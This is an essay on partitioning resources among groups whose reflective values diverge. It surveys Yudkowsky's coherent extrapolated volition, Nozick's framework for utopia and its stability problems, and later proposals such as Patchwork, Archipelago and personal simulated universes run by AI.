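# Partitioning resources among groups whose idealized values diverge

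## When reflection does not bring people together

Partitioning is one proposed way to handle shared resources when people would still want incompatible worlds after thinking as well as they possibly could. Each person or community gets a zone, which is a share of land, computing power or space, and runs it by their own values. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a framework of this kind in 1974, on the scale of communities. Writers on the long-term future have since returned to the idea because they expect advanced AI to make far more resources available and decisions about them far harder to undo.

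### Idealized values

Many disagreements would not need a partition because better evidence could resolve them. Two people may disagree about whether to legalise euthanasia, for example, only because they predict different consequences. This section concerns disagreements that better evidence would not resolve. Philosophers identify them using the notion of idealized values, meaning what a person would want after knowing more, thinking longer and correcting errors by standards that the person accepts.

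In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) illustrates the notion with two examples. In the first, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wants. In the second, Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, though he says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of what Fred wants on reflection, because Fred would recoil from the plan if he became the person he hopes to be.

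Yudkowsky wanted a very powerful AI to apply this reasoning to everyone at once. It would work out what humankind would wish for if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and act where those wishes cohere.

The hope behind such a plan is that people's idealized values would mostly cohere. If ignorance, haste and self-deception cause most moral conflict, then removing them should bring people close together, and one plan for the future could suit nearly everybody. Recent history gives some support for this, since over the last few hundred years opinion in much of the world has moved in the same direction on slavery, democracy and the position of women. But Yudkowsky did not assume that idealized values would cohere. He used "spread" to mean the unpredictability of a person's idealized wishes, and where the spread is large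 he wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide.

### Why idealized values may stay apart

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead people to the same values. People with very different outlooks already favour health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement reveals little about their ultimate ends. For example, a hedonist thinks that only pleasure and the absence of pain matter in themselves, while someone else may think that a good life consists in getting what one wants. Both would vote to cure malaria. But if they had the means to perfect a life, they would disagree about how to do it, because the hedonist's perfect life may resemble one undifferentiated state of bliss, with hardly any wants left to satisfy.

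Even people who accept the same moral theory could disagree about which future is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both reason their way to classical utilitarianism, the view that one should produce the greatest total of happiness. They would still have to settle what happiness is, which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, from a vast range including many no human has ever had. Other theories add further choices, such as whether anything besides welfare matters and how to trade one good against another. If only a narrow set of futures comes close to the best on each view, two people who disagree on one of these points could each regard the other's ideal world as mostly wasted. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare relying on shared human preferences to hoping that two people will pick the same needle out of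 an astronomically large haystack.

People can also reflect in different ways. When an intuition clashes with a simple principle, some people give up the intuition and others give up the principle. People also differ in which arguments move them, whether they mind being inconsistent, and how much they are willing to let reflection change them. Asking their idealized selves which method is right would not help, because they would first have to choose how to idealize themselves.

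Reflection could enlarge small differences in values. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. If so, people agree as much as they do partly because nobody has reflected for long enough to move far apart. Technology would let reflection go further, since people may be able to alter their own minds and consult AI advisers with different training.

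One such disagreement is already visible. A contributor to the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human in its values with people who hope for successors radically unlike present humanity. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they disagree about what should come afterwards.

The walkers analogy assumes that nothing steers them. If there are moral facts, and good arguments draw any careful thinker towards them, then people who start with very different values could end up agreeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that convergence is more likely in that case. They reply that the correct view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien, so some would learn it and not care, and others would avoid learning it. This is a guess about motivation, and nobody has data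 on how a thousand years of reflection would change a person. The argument for divergence is also stronger for someone who doubts that there are moral facts to find.

Agreement can come from pressure as well as from insight, so the agreement of the last few centuries does not prove that reflection brings people together. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Lasting divergence therefore looks like a serious possibility, though perhaps no more than that, which is reason enough to ask what people should do about it.

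### Four responses

If people's idealized values still differ after reflection, they could merge them into one goal that gives each view some weight, and pursue that goal everywhere. This gives up the worlds that people most wanted, because a blend of two exacting ideals can be poor by the standards of both. For example, a life that is half featureless bliss and half hard-won achievement would disappoint both a hedonist and someone who prizes achievement.

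A more cautious course is to act only on what people agree about. Yudkowsky's rules lean this way, though he had begun to doubt them by the time he published. He required strong agreement and no strong disagreement, and he required less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Under this approach, whatever people dispute stays undone. With vast resources that could be nearly everything, since shared priorities such as ending disease and extreme poverty would use only a small fraction of what a spacefaring civilization could have.

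Majority rule produces decisions but disadvantages minorities, including those who care far more about an issue than the majority does. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, voters could ban an activity that means little to them but a great deal to the few who value it.

If people's values still diverge after reflection, the remaining option is to divide resources among them. Moorhouse and MacAskill sketch an example in which people with common-sense ideals turn the Milky Way into a utopia, while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible wherever it occurs, take all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gives up control over the other's share, so it has to tolerate practices there that it finds monstrous, unless a common rule forbids them.

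Yudkowsky saw another drawback when he considered an AI that would grant each individual their own wish. Such an AI would avoid what he called a tyranny of the extrapolated majority, but he rejected it as a starting point. People who decide together can later choose to divide, but once a founding rule has divided them, they may have no way to come together again and correct it. He therefore called the arrangement a "one-way hatch". Its designers would have to define correctly, on the first attempt, who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. In his hard case, an AI that served only an infant's own wishes might steer the infant away from becoming an ordinary human adult, because that aim is the parents' and not the infant's.

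This is an objection to starting with a partition, and Yudkowsky allowed that individual wishes might make sense as the outcome of a collective process. The four responses can also be combined. For example, a partition can rest on a few rules that everyone accepts, and a majority can govern inside a zone.

### How much there is to divide

The largest thing anyone has proposed to divide is the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of space is speeding up and carries distant galaxies out of reach. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth now could never reach a galaxy that is currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. Less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe today lie inside that limit, and the share is shrinking. The calculation assumes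 the standard cosmological model, and the limits would need recalculating if the expansion does not keep accelerating.

Estimates of the number of stars inside the limit vary. Arbital's online entry *Cosmic endowment* gives about 4 × 10²⁰ stars that probes from Earth could reach. The astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe* gives about 2 × 10²¹ stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass. MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), use roughly 10²² star systems. Probes travel more slowly than radio signals, which may account for part of the gap. The differences hardly matter here, because even the lowest figure, divided equally among eight billion people, would give each person 50 billion stars, about a quarter of the Milky Way.

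That would be enough to end a quarrel between groups with saturating preferences, which a modest amount of resources nearly satisfies, so more adds little. It might not be enough for groups with linear preferences, who always value twice the resources twice as much.

Suppose Ana and Ben have 1,000 star systems to divide. Ana wants a good home for her community, and with *x* systems she gets *x*/(*x* + 1) of everything she could want, which is half with one system, 90% with nine and 99% with 99. Ben wants as many happy lives as possible, and with *x* systems he gets *x*/1,000 of the most he could get. An equal split leaves Ana at 99.8% and Ben at 50%. If Ana takes 99 systems and Ben takes 901, Ana drops to 99% and Ben rises to 90.1%.

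Two people like Ana could peacefully share almost any large quantity of resources. Ana and Ben can also both get close to what they want, which is one source of the gains from trade. But when two people like Ben have rival ideas of which lives are worth creating, every system one gains is one the other loses. Having more systems doesn't change this unless they find a use for them that serves both ideas.

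Most people probably have preferences of both kinds. MacAskill and Assadi discuss a model in which the benefit of spending on oneself levels off, while the benefit of spending on moral aims stays roughly proportional to the amount spent. A person who fits the model spends on their own comfort first and, once rich enough, puts every further dollar into the moral aim. Abundance might therefore make people more altruistic, but it would also lead them to act mostly on their linear preferences, which more stars cannot satisfy.

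A linear preference also doesn't have to be altruistic. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss at exactly twice 1,000 years, or want to own galaxies for the sake of owning them. The very rich have so far shown little sign of becoming altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn at a 5% real return.

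The terms of a division matter because of its size and also because it might last. On Earth, later generations can sometimes redraw a bad border. MacAskill and Assadi think that groups might divide space in rough proportion to their power at the time of settlement. They say this first division could persist because AI systems that copy themselves exactly could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and because the holder of a star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* likens the first possibility to having the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, rule on the US Constitution. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that events with effects this persistent are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive. Both mechanisms are still speculative,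 but if either works, a group that happened to be weak in the decade of settlement could stay poor for as long as stars exist.

### What a partition has to settle

Anyone who proposes a partition has to say who gets how much. Equal shares for each person would divide resources very differently from shares in proportion to present power. And as Ana and Ben show, an equal number of stars can leave people very unequally satisfied.

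A partition also needs rules about who may object to what happens inside a zone. Residents have an obvious claim. People elsewhere who cannot bear the thought of what goes on there may think they have one too, but if every such objection counts, holders can hardly govern by their own values. The partition also needs rules about who may leave, what they may take with them, and what happens to those who never chose their zone, including all children. Finally, someone has to enforce these rules. The enforcer, whether a human institution or an AI, needs enough strength to keep the zones from attacking one another, and residents need some assurance that it will not use that strength to rule them.

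## Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick left most of these matters for the people in each community to settle. Most of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state, whose only functions are to protect people against force, theft and fraud and to enforce contracts. In the last part, Nozick sets out his framework and asks whether so modest a state could inspire anyone. He had first given that part as a talk in 1969, and he meant its argument to work even for readers who reject his theory of rights.

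### The possible-worlds model

Nozick takes utopia to be the best world imaginable for each person who lives in it. Since people would choose different worlds, he explores the idea through a thought experiment.

Each person can create a world by imagining it and its inhabitants, who need not be anyone now alive. Every rational inhabitant can then stay, or imagine a world they like better and move there, and the inhabitants of that world can do the same. The old world continues without the people who left, and its creator may leave too. A world is stable if everyone who started in it chooses to stay.

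Nozick calls a world an association if all its inhabitants may leave for any other association they can imagine. If some of them may not, he calls it an east-berlin, after East Berlin, whose residents could not freely cross the Berlin Wall when he wrote. An east-berlin might keep its population for centuries without anyone liking life there. People stay in a stable association because they can't think of a better one that would last.

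Someone imagining a world could cheat by filling it with people who want nothing more than to be that person's slaves and who would never leave. Nozick therefore forbids describing a world so that its inhabitants must want to live there or obey a particular person, or giving them an upbringing that the creator knows will produce those wants. In *The framework for utopia* (2011), the philosopher Ralf Bader suggests the simpler rule of generating the inhabitants at random.

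### What members receive

A stable association could not have an absolute monarch. The subjects would be better off in the same world without the monarch, so they would imagine that world and go there. Similarly, any group whose members would all do better on their own would secede, so a stable association contains no such group.

Nozick argues from this that members of a stable association receive about what they contribute. Suppose a band of four earns $100 a night, or $130 with a singer. The band will keep her only if she costs them no more than $30. But she needn't accept $10, because a similar band would gain by offering her $20, and a third by offering $25. The bands can't hold her pay down by agreement, because she can always imagine another band outside the agreement. Her pay rises to about $30, the amount she adds to the band's earnings, which economists call her marginal contribution.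 Nozick concludes that associations compete for members much as firms compete for workers.

People could still share equally. If everyone in a world accepts some other principle of distribution, they will follow it, but the agreement has to be unanimous because dissenters will leave. Members can also give part of their share away. Nozick admits that the principle everyone accepts might be atrocious.

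Nozick adds that what people get from an association, such as good company, can be worth far more to them than what the others give up to provide it. He therefore expects stable associations to bring together people with different talents who enjoy one another, and thinks nobody would choose to be the one outstanding member of a group of inferiors.

### Whether anything is stable

This describes what stable associations would be like if any existed. Nozick doesn't prove that any do, and he points out that game theorists had only partly solved similar problems.

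Nozick relates his condition to the core, an idea from game theory. A coalition is a group of players who can act together. It blocks a division of goods if it could make all its members better off without outside help, and the core is the set of divisions that no coalition blocks. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains, this differs from a bargaining game, where a compromise needs every player's agreement.

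Sometimes the core is empty. Suppose Kim, Lou and Max divide a dollar by majority vote, and begin with a third each. Kim and Lou can vote themselves 50 cents each and leave Max with nothing. Max can then offer Lou 60 cents and keep 40, which is better for both of them. Kim, who now has nothing, can offer Max an even split, and so on without end. No cleverer division would stop this. To survive, a division must already give every pair at least a dollar between them, or that pair would vote to change it:

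*k* + *l* ≥ 1, *l* + *m* ≥ 1, *k* + *m* ≥ 1.

Adding the three lines gives 2(*k* + *l* + *m*) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least $1.50, but there is only a dollar.

The three would have the same trouble as partners in a business that any two of them could run just as profitably. A fourth partner would solve the problem, because the four could form two businesses with 50 cents for each person, and nobody could form a group whose members all did better. In Nozick's model the person left out can imagine a fourth partner, but in the real world there may not be one.

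Nozick gives another case with no stable outcome. Suppose that above a certain size a community of *n* people produces a total benefit of *n*². If they share it equally, each gets *n*, so people keep leaving for larger communities. This case is also awkward for his claim about marginal contributions. Ten people produce 100 and nine produce 81, so each of the ten adds 19. Giving all ten their marginal contribution would take 190, almost twice what they produce.

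Game theorists can guarantee stability by loosening its definition. *Partition-based Stability of Coalitional Games* (2023) defines two looser kinds of stability and shows that every game has outcomes that meet them. The justification for the looser of the two is that a group should be able to break away only with the consent of everyone affected. Under this rule, Kim and Lou could not drop Max unless Max agreed. This would be a poor repair for Nozick, because a world whose members need permission to leave is what he calls an east-berlin.

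### Two definitions of stability

Philosophers also disagree about what "stable" should mean. On the non-circular definition, a world is stable if and only if nobody in it can imagine a better one. The circular definition counts only better worlds that are themselves stable. Nozick's wording is closer to the circular definition, since a better world that would immediately fall apart is hardly a real alternative, though he recognized that he was explaining stability in terms of itself.

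Bader thinks the circular definition is harmless. To find out whether a world is stable, one asks whether anyone in it prefers another world and, if so, whether anyone in that world prefers a third, continuing until the answer is clear. Later critics proved four theorems about the model, which they named indeterminacy, stable dystopia, nobody's utopia and redundancy. They took these as decisive reasons to reject the circular definition. Some small cases show how each problem can arise.

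Suppose Carla and Dev always live together and can imagine only three worlds: by the sea, in a town and in the mountains. Carla likes the sea best and the mountains least, Dev has the opposite order, and both put the town second. Assume that the town is stable. Dev would then leave the sea for the town, and Carla would leave the mountains for it, so neither of those worlds is stable. Nobody in the town then has a better stable world to go to, which confirms the assumption. But the same argument works if we start by assuming that the sea is stable, or the mountains. The circular definition is therefore indeterminate, because it permits three different answers, and Bader's chain of questions goes round in a loop. If the answer is the town, it is also nobody's utopia, since Carla and Dev would both rather be somewhere else.

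A stable dystopia is just as easy to construct. Ruth is wretched in a world where she lives alone. She would rather live with Tom, but Tom would leave her for a solitary world that he likes better than any other. Because Tom's solitary world is stable, the shared one is not. Ruth therefore has no better stable world to go to, so her own world is stable too. If stable worlds are utopias, then her world is a utopia even though she is wretched in it.

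The words "that is also stable" make no difference if everyone can imagine a world that is best both for them and for everybody else in it. Every lesser world then has a stable rival, so both definitions pick out the same worlds.

The non-circular definition gives more sensible results in these cases. Ruth's world is unstable, and Carla and Dev have no utopia to share, which supports Nozick's view that different people need different utopias. But very few worlds may qualify, because one person who can imagine something better is enough to disqualify a world, even if the better world could never last.

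Both definitions require that worlds not keep improving without limit. Someone with linear preferences could always imagine a world with more resources, so they would never find a best one. Bader avoids this problem by comparing only worlds' institutions and holding other circumstances fixed. On his reading, the model therefore concerns how people live together and does not determine how much each person has.

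### The framework in the actual world

For the actual world, Nozick proposes a wide range of communities that people can found, join if the members admit them, reshape and leave. To show why one community isn't enough, he lists many people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Yogi Berra and the reader's parents, and asks the reader to describe the society that would be best for all of them.

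He lists four ways in which this falls short of the model:

- People can't create the companions they want, so a community may never find enough members.
- Communities affect one another, and need ways to defend themselves and settle disputes. In the model, an association affects others only by drawing away their members.
- Finding out about other communities and moving to them costs something.
- Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they won't leave.

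Nozick accepts that a close approximation to the model might be worse than something quite unlike it. Bader also concludes that when the model is only approximated, stability no longer shows that people are content. They may stay because they can't afford to move, because somebody stops them, or because each is waiting for the others to go first. Bader therefore counts a lasting community as a utopia only if its members would stay if they faced no coercion and no costs of moving.

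The communities need not be liberal. A commune can require its members to share their income equally and refuse to exempt anyone who stays, although Nozick would not let a nation do this. His explanation is partly that members of a small community can't avoid one another and partly that they may own their land jointly. He has no answer for a village with public streets, where a majority might want to ban whatever offends it.

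### Filters and designs

Nozick thinks that no one kind of society would be best for everybody, but he argues that even utopians who disagree should want the framework. They could try to work out the best society just by thinking, which he calls a design device and compares to cavemen meeting to decide on the best possible society for all time. A filter device instead starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. The framework works this way, since people try out communities and then leave or change the ones they dislike. Some communities fail, others attract members and imitators, and better communities give people better ideas for new ones. People can also retry an idea that failed earlier, whereas evolution can't easily bring back a lost mutation.

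Nozick's framework filters out communities that people choose to leave. This requires less knowledge than designing a good community, but a community can survive the filter because leaving is hard, or because its members have never thought carefully about what they want. The framework depends on people's actual choices, which may be far from their idealized values. Bader adds that if people are reluctant to try new things, a state that pays for experiments might find good communities faster than a minimal state would.

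### From the framework to the minimal state

Nozick sorts utopians into three kinds and thinks that nearly all of them can accept the framework. Existential utopians, who want their kind of community to exist for those who choose it, can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionary utopians, who want everyone to join but will use only persuasion, can accept it. Imperialistic utopians, who are willing to force people into their pattern, will oppose it until everyone agrees with them.

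Nozick then identifies the framework with the minimal state. A central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle disputes they couldn't resolve peacefully themselves, and enforce each person's right to leave. He doesn't say how people would control this authority, and he admits that debts, family obligations and children's knowledge of other ways of life raise hard problems.

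Bader finds three arguments for the minimal state in Nozick's framework. One is that it is inspiring, but mainly to those who already value people's freedom to pursue their own ideals. Another is that it is the best means to utopia, but this depends on facts that vary from place to place. He thinks the most promising argument is that the minimal state is common ground, because it leaves room for all communities. A more extensive state restricts what communities can be like, and somebody might want to live in a community that it restricts.

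Bader argues that this proves less than Nozick wanted. It gives a reason to have no more than a minimal state, but no reason to have even that much, and it doesn't settle who owns what. Its only test of a society is whether the living members are in the communities they prefer, so a ruler could meet it by killing or brainwashing the discontented. The blog post *What is Utopia?* (2016), from Philosophical Disquisitions, gives a milder example, in which an overbearing mother drills her child into wanting to be a dancer. It suggests counting only preferences that are authentically a person's own, but notes that people disagree about what makes a preference authentic.

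To rule out such cases, Nozick would have to bring back the theory of rights from earlier in the book. Bader concludes that the chapter is most charitably read as extra support for that theory. If so, objections to the theory also threaten the framework. For example, Jared Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that the first part of Nozick's book fails to justify even a minimal state.

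### Is the framework neutral?

If the framework stops imperialists from doing what they think is right, it seems to take sides. Mark Fowler's *Stability and Utopia* (1980), quoted by Bader, objects that, as the communities see it, "the minimal state is forcing its ideals on them". Philosophical Disquisitions makes the related point that the framework was attractive because it was neutral about which world is best, and that it loses some of that appeal once it has to reject certain answers.

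Bader replies that imperialists can run their own community exactly as they like, as long as they leave other people alone. He gives a reason for this limit that does not depend on rights. Everyone's preferences about their own community could, in principle, be satisfied together, but preferences about other people's communities could not. If two churches each want the whole world to convert, at least one must be disappointed, although both could have a town of their own. Utopia is supposed to be best for each person, so Bader counts only the preferences that everyone could satisfy at once.

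That is a good argument against letting one group rule the rest, but it doesn't make the framework neutral. A monk who wants only a quiet monastery can get everything he wants, but a missionary who cares about every soul on Earth can't as long as other people disagree with him.

Nozick has another reply from earlier in the book, where he argues that a rule with an independent justification is not unfair merely because some people do worse under it. A law against theft, for example, frustrates thieves more than other people. But his justification for the minimal state's rules is his theory of rights, which he meant to leave out of this chapter. He also accepts that the framework rules some things out, since he would require it to stay voluntary permanently. Individuals could still contract out of it, even into slavery, but only for themselves. If a whole generation did so, he expects the framework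 would start working again when the next generation came of age.

### Unequal starting wealth

Another objection is that people who start with nothing have no real choice of community. Suppose 100 people own all the land in a valley and 900 own none. All 1,000 are free to found a community, but the 900 have nowhere to put one. They can only join communities that will admit them, and on Nozick's account a community normally admits people who bring in at least as much as they take out. The 900 can therefore choose only among the ways of life that the landowners offer them. This can't happen in the model, where a poor person can imagine a world with plenty of land. Nozick's list of differences between the model and the actual world leaves out the shortage of land.

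Nozick can reply that the 900 have no complaint if the landowners acquired the valley justly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, he judges what people own by how they came to own it. He also denies that having no alternatives is the same as being coerced. In his example, almost everyone wants to live in communist communities, and someone who doesn't may have no choice but to conform. Nozick says nobody has violated this person's rights, because nobody has a duty to help make another way of life possible. The landowners also remain free to share what they have.

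The first two replies again depend on Nozick's theory of rights, and the third depends on the landowners' generosity. By Bader's test of utopia, however, if the 900 stay where they are only because they can't afford to live the way they would prefer, their communities may be stable but are not utopias. Bader allows that a state might have to do more than the minimum to lower the costs of moving. By the same reasoning, giving the 900 some land could bring the valley closer to utopia. But Nozick's minimal state could not take that land from its owners except to correct an earlier injustice.

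## Later designs, from archipelagos to private simulated worlds

Nozick only sketched the authority that would keep the peace between communities. Later proposals range from having almost no common authority to giving the job to a superintelligent AI. Their writers also disagree about whether a zone should belong to a large community, a single person, or a group of some size in between.

### Communities with almost nothing above them

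In *The Liberal Archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003) argues that freedom of association is what makes a society free when its members belong to groups with very different cultures. People form associations that set and enforce rules for their members, and anyone who won't comply has to leave. These associations need not divide up the land. Kukathas pictures competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no single authority at the top, so the same person might answer to a church in one matter and a trade guild in another.

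Kukathas gives cultural groups no special legal rights. He wants to protect each person's liberty to live by their conscience, and members who object to a group's rules can leave it. The state has little to do, though *The Inviolable Conscience* (Mises Review, 2005) notes that he still allows it a role despite his sympathy with some forms of anarchism.

This scheme protects the convictions people actually have, which might not survive reflection. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that freedom of association is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by beliefs they never chose. Kukathas suggests that a fisherman may have more interest in shielding his view of the world from challenge than in questioning it. Someone dividing resources by idealized values would first ask what the fisherman would think after hearing the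 challenge.

Curtis Yarvin's *Patchwork* (2008) also does without a common government. Yarvin, a programmer who then wrote as Mencius Moldbug, wanted to replace today's states with a great many small sovereign territories, each owned by a joint-stock corporation. Shareholders would control the management. Residents would have no vote but could move to another territory. He thought this would cure bad government, because owners who governed well would attract residents and make their land more valuable. He called it "a modified version of monarchy", with shareholders in place of a royal family.

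No court could hold a corporation to its promises. Residents would give up political freedom, and would keep freedom of thought and association only because the owners had an interest in allowing it. Residents who cost the owners more than they paid would have little protection, and no other territory would have to admit them.

A corporation's own soldiers might also turn on it. When a commenter on Econlib's *Edward Stringham writes* (2009) raised this danger, Yarvin replied that a "cryptographic command chain" would make loyalty unnecessary. The weapons would respond only to the shareholders, so mutineers couldn't use them. This would make the owners safer but could make residents less safe, because rulers have usually needed soldiers who were willing to obey, which puts some limit on what they can order.

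In *centrism and the business ontology of patchwork* (2018), Xenogothic treats sovereign corporations as worth considering but sees no reason to keep the business analogy. The blogger Scott Alexander likes Yarvin's early safeguards, at least as speculative fiction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, he complains that Yarvin now wants readers not to worry about Donald Trump, who has adopted none of those safeguards.

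### Archipelago and UniGov

Alexander's own design has a much stronger central authority. He described it in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex, as a response to a problem with the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others.

On a strict reading, only violence and theft count as harm. A looser reading includes indirect harms, such as advertising that leads people to smoke. Alexander also gives the example of free doughnuts that colleagues left in the doctors' lounge while he was on a diet. Hardly anyone accepts the strict reading. But on the loose one, opponents of gay marriage can say it spreads disease, and opponents of religious schools can say the schools lead to hate crimes. Each side then has grounds for banning what the other values, so the arguments never end.

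Alexander imagines that a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives, social justice activists, free-market enthusiasts and dieters all found communities. Each has a charter, which can set up anything from an absolute monarchy to a direct democracy. The communities then form a united government, UniGov, with these powers:

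- **War.** Every community contributes to an army whose main job is to stop any of them from invading another.
- **Spillovers.** UniGov can stop a community from harming others, for example through carbon emissions.
- **Information.** Each community decides how much contact it wants with outside media, and UniGov prevents others from forcing more on it.
- **Movement.** Anyone can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. UniGov punishes any community that tries to hold them back.
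- **Children.** UniGov sets strict rules on child-rearing, and its representatives teach every child about the other communities and how to leave.
- **Taxes.** Some parents might move to a high-tax community for its schools and leave once their children have grown up. UniGov can charge them extra tax afterwards.

Every resident can therefore leave for free. The capital admits anyone, and people who gather enough support get a ship to found their own community.

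Alexander thinks this would appeal across the political spectrum. Libertarians would get a government that does very little, and conservatives would get close communities with shared values. The left would get a remedy for oppression, because a factory owner has a reason to let workers unionise if they can all leave for a communally owned factory nearby.

He compares UniGov to a minimal state, apart from its rules about children and taxes. But when he discusses racial segregation, he adds reparations and taxes that move money from richer communities to poorer ones. These measures go further than Nozick's minimal state and would help people like the 900 in the valley who own no land.

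### Objections to Archipelago

Alexander doubted that Archipelago was practical. The real world has no empty archipelago to settle, and most people are tied to a place by property, friends, family and work. Americans can move to another state by driving there and renting a room, yet few do for political reasons. He still thought societies could gradually become more like Archipelago. For example, they could tolerate a conservative Christian law school whose rules most people dislike, or let people spend more of their lives in online communities with their own norms.

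The LessWrong post *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* criticises the essay as both wrong and one of the blog's defining posts. A comment on the post gives the secession of California or Texas as an example of a move towards Archipelago, which the essay's argument would favour. But the example leaves out UniGov. No higher government could make an independent Texas let people leave or teach its children about other places, so Texas would be closer to one of Yarvin's territories.

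A second objection is that victims of oppression shouldn't have to leave their homes. Alexander agrees that this is unfair, but replies that when nobody has managed to end the oppression, a way out is much better than none. He guessed that Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, would probably have joined a separate community of former slaves. A reader corrected him with a passage that Cave Complex reprints in *Patchwork, A Reader*. In it, Douglass, speaking for free Black Americans in 1849, rejects emigration to Liberia: "Our minds are made up to live here if we can". Alexander amended the post. The correction weakens his case, since a right to leave does little for people who mainly want to stay where they are as equals.

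Critics also say that Archipelago would permit racial segregation. Alexander accepts that white separatists could have their own communities. He argues that segregation in the American South was so harmful partly because white people controlled the government and took what they wanted from Black communities. In Archipelago, Black communities would govern themselves, and UniGov would protect them and redistribute money to the poorer ones. This answer depends on UniGov being strong and impartial, which the essay mostly assumes.

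The blog Survey & Range criticises all these schemes, from Nozick's to Alexander's, for extending rules about individuals within a nation to relations between nations. It identifies consent as a serious complication, because one adult's agreement binds only that adult, while a community's charter also binds residents who later change their minds and children born there.

Archipelago doesn't end the argument about harm either, because UniGov has to decide which spillovers count. Carbon emissions are an easy case, but a strict religious town might complain that the lively port across the bay tempts its young people away. Alexander says people can argue forever about this kind of indirect harm. He could reply that such disputes would be rarer, because most people would live among neighbours who had chosen the same rules.

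### A universe for each person

Even a community of like-minded people can have an unhappy member. In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes avoiding this by giving everyone a separate world. He splits the task of aligning AI with human values into three parts: finding out what each person values, combining the results in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the combination. He assumes researchers will solve the first part. He thinks the second is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, and separate worlds would make it unnecessary.

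Each person would live in their own simulated universe, which a superintelligent AI would keep adjusting to their idealized values. People could enter as software copies of their minds, or keep their biological bodies and have robots look after them. The other inhabitants could be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences. A person could be a king, a slave or a villain, and could undo choices they regretted. Two people could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values. A shared universe would suit each of them less well than a private one, so Yampolskiy wants them to have a "divorce" option.

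Another superintelligence would run base reality, the physical world that contains the computers, and allocate resources among the universes. Yampolskiy lists several weaknesses of this plan:

- People with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or base reality itself.
- The superintelligence in charge of base reality could cause problems of its own.
- Living in a fake world might harm people psychologically, even if they couldn't tell that it was fake.
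- Measures of how well a universe suits its user are hard to design and easy to abuse.

He also advises against making the universes compete, because their AIs might turn on one another. He leaves the security of the computers for later work.

Yampolskiy claims that this approach is better for everyone except people who want others to get less of what they value. The earlier example of Ben, who wants as many happy lives as possible, suggests otherwise. A universe full of zombies would give Ben only the appearance of happy lives. If the inhabitants were conscious, Ben would want as much computing power as he could get, and the AI would have to weigh his claim against everyone else's. The problem of combining people's values would then return as a problem of dividing resources.

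The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues more modestly that an AI with a reasonable way to combine different people's values could at least build everyone a private utopia, as isolated from the others as they wished. This is a lower bound, since people might agree on something better. Groups could also pool their shares, and the AI could create companions for anyone who wanted them. Only people alive when the AI starts work would have a claim of their own, so later generations would depend on what those people wanted for them.

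Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts that isolated utopias would work for people who spend much of their lives competing for status. Created companions could provide the competition, but Dai worries that some people would create enemies to punish or inferiors to lord it over. Kosoy would forbid anyone to simulate an existing person without consent, but would still allow people to create inferiors, which Kosoy admits could be bad. The proposal has no equivalent of Nozick's ban on imagining willing slaves, unless the people with claims insist on one.

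Dai also asks why a large group wouldn't outweigh the victim if they wanted to punish a simulated copy of someone they hated. In reply, Kosoy proposes a bargaining procedure that at first ignores what people want for others.

Dai still worries about waste, since many utopias might produce little of value for the resources they used. Kosoy accepts that some would look poor to a utilitarian, but prefers them to a future in which an AI with worthless goals takes everything. Many other ways of dividing resources would also meet that low standard.

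### How open the borders are

In *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson separates three things that every utopia has to manage: its garden (life among its own members), its wall (how it deals with outsiders), and its world (the wider order it belongs to). He imagines a human quarter in a city full of aliens. The quarter is too small to supply itself, so the humans have to trade and work with beings they can't understand or simply trust.

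Each utopia has to learn how to tend its own garden, because gardens depend on details of the people in them. Utopias can use more similar walls, because a way of dealing with strangers that doesn't require understanding them will work with many kinds of stranger. Hanson's example is paying for results. A community that can't judge foreign engineers, for instance, could pay them only once their bridge is carrying traffic.

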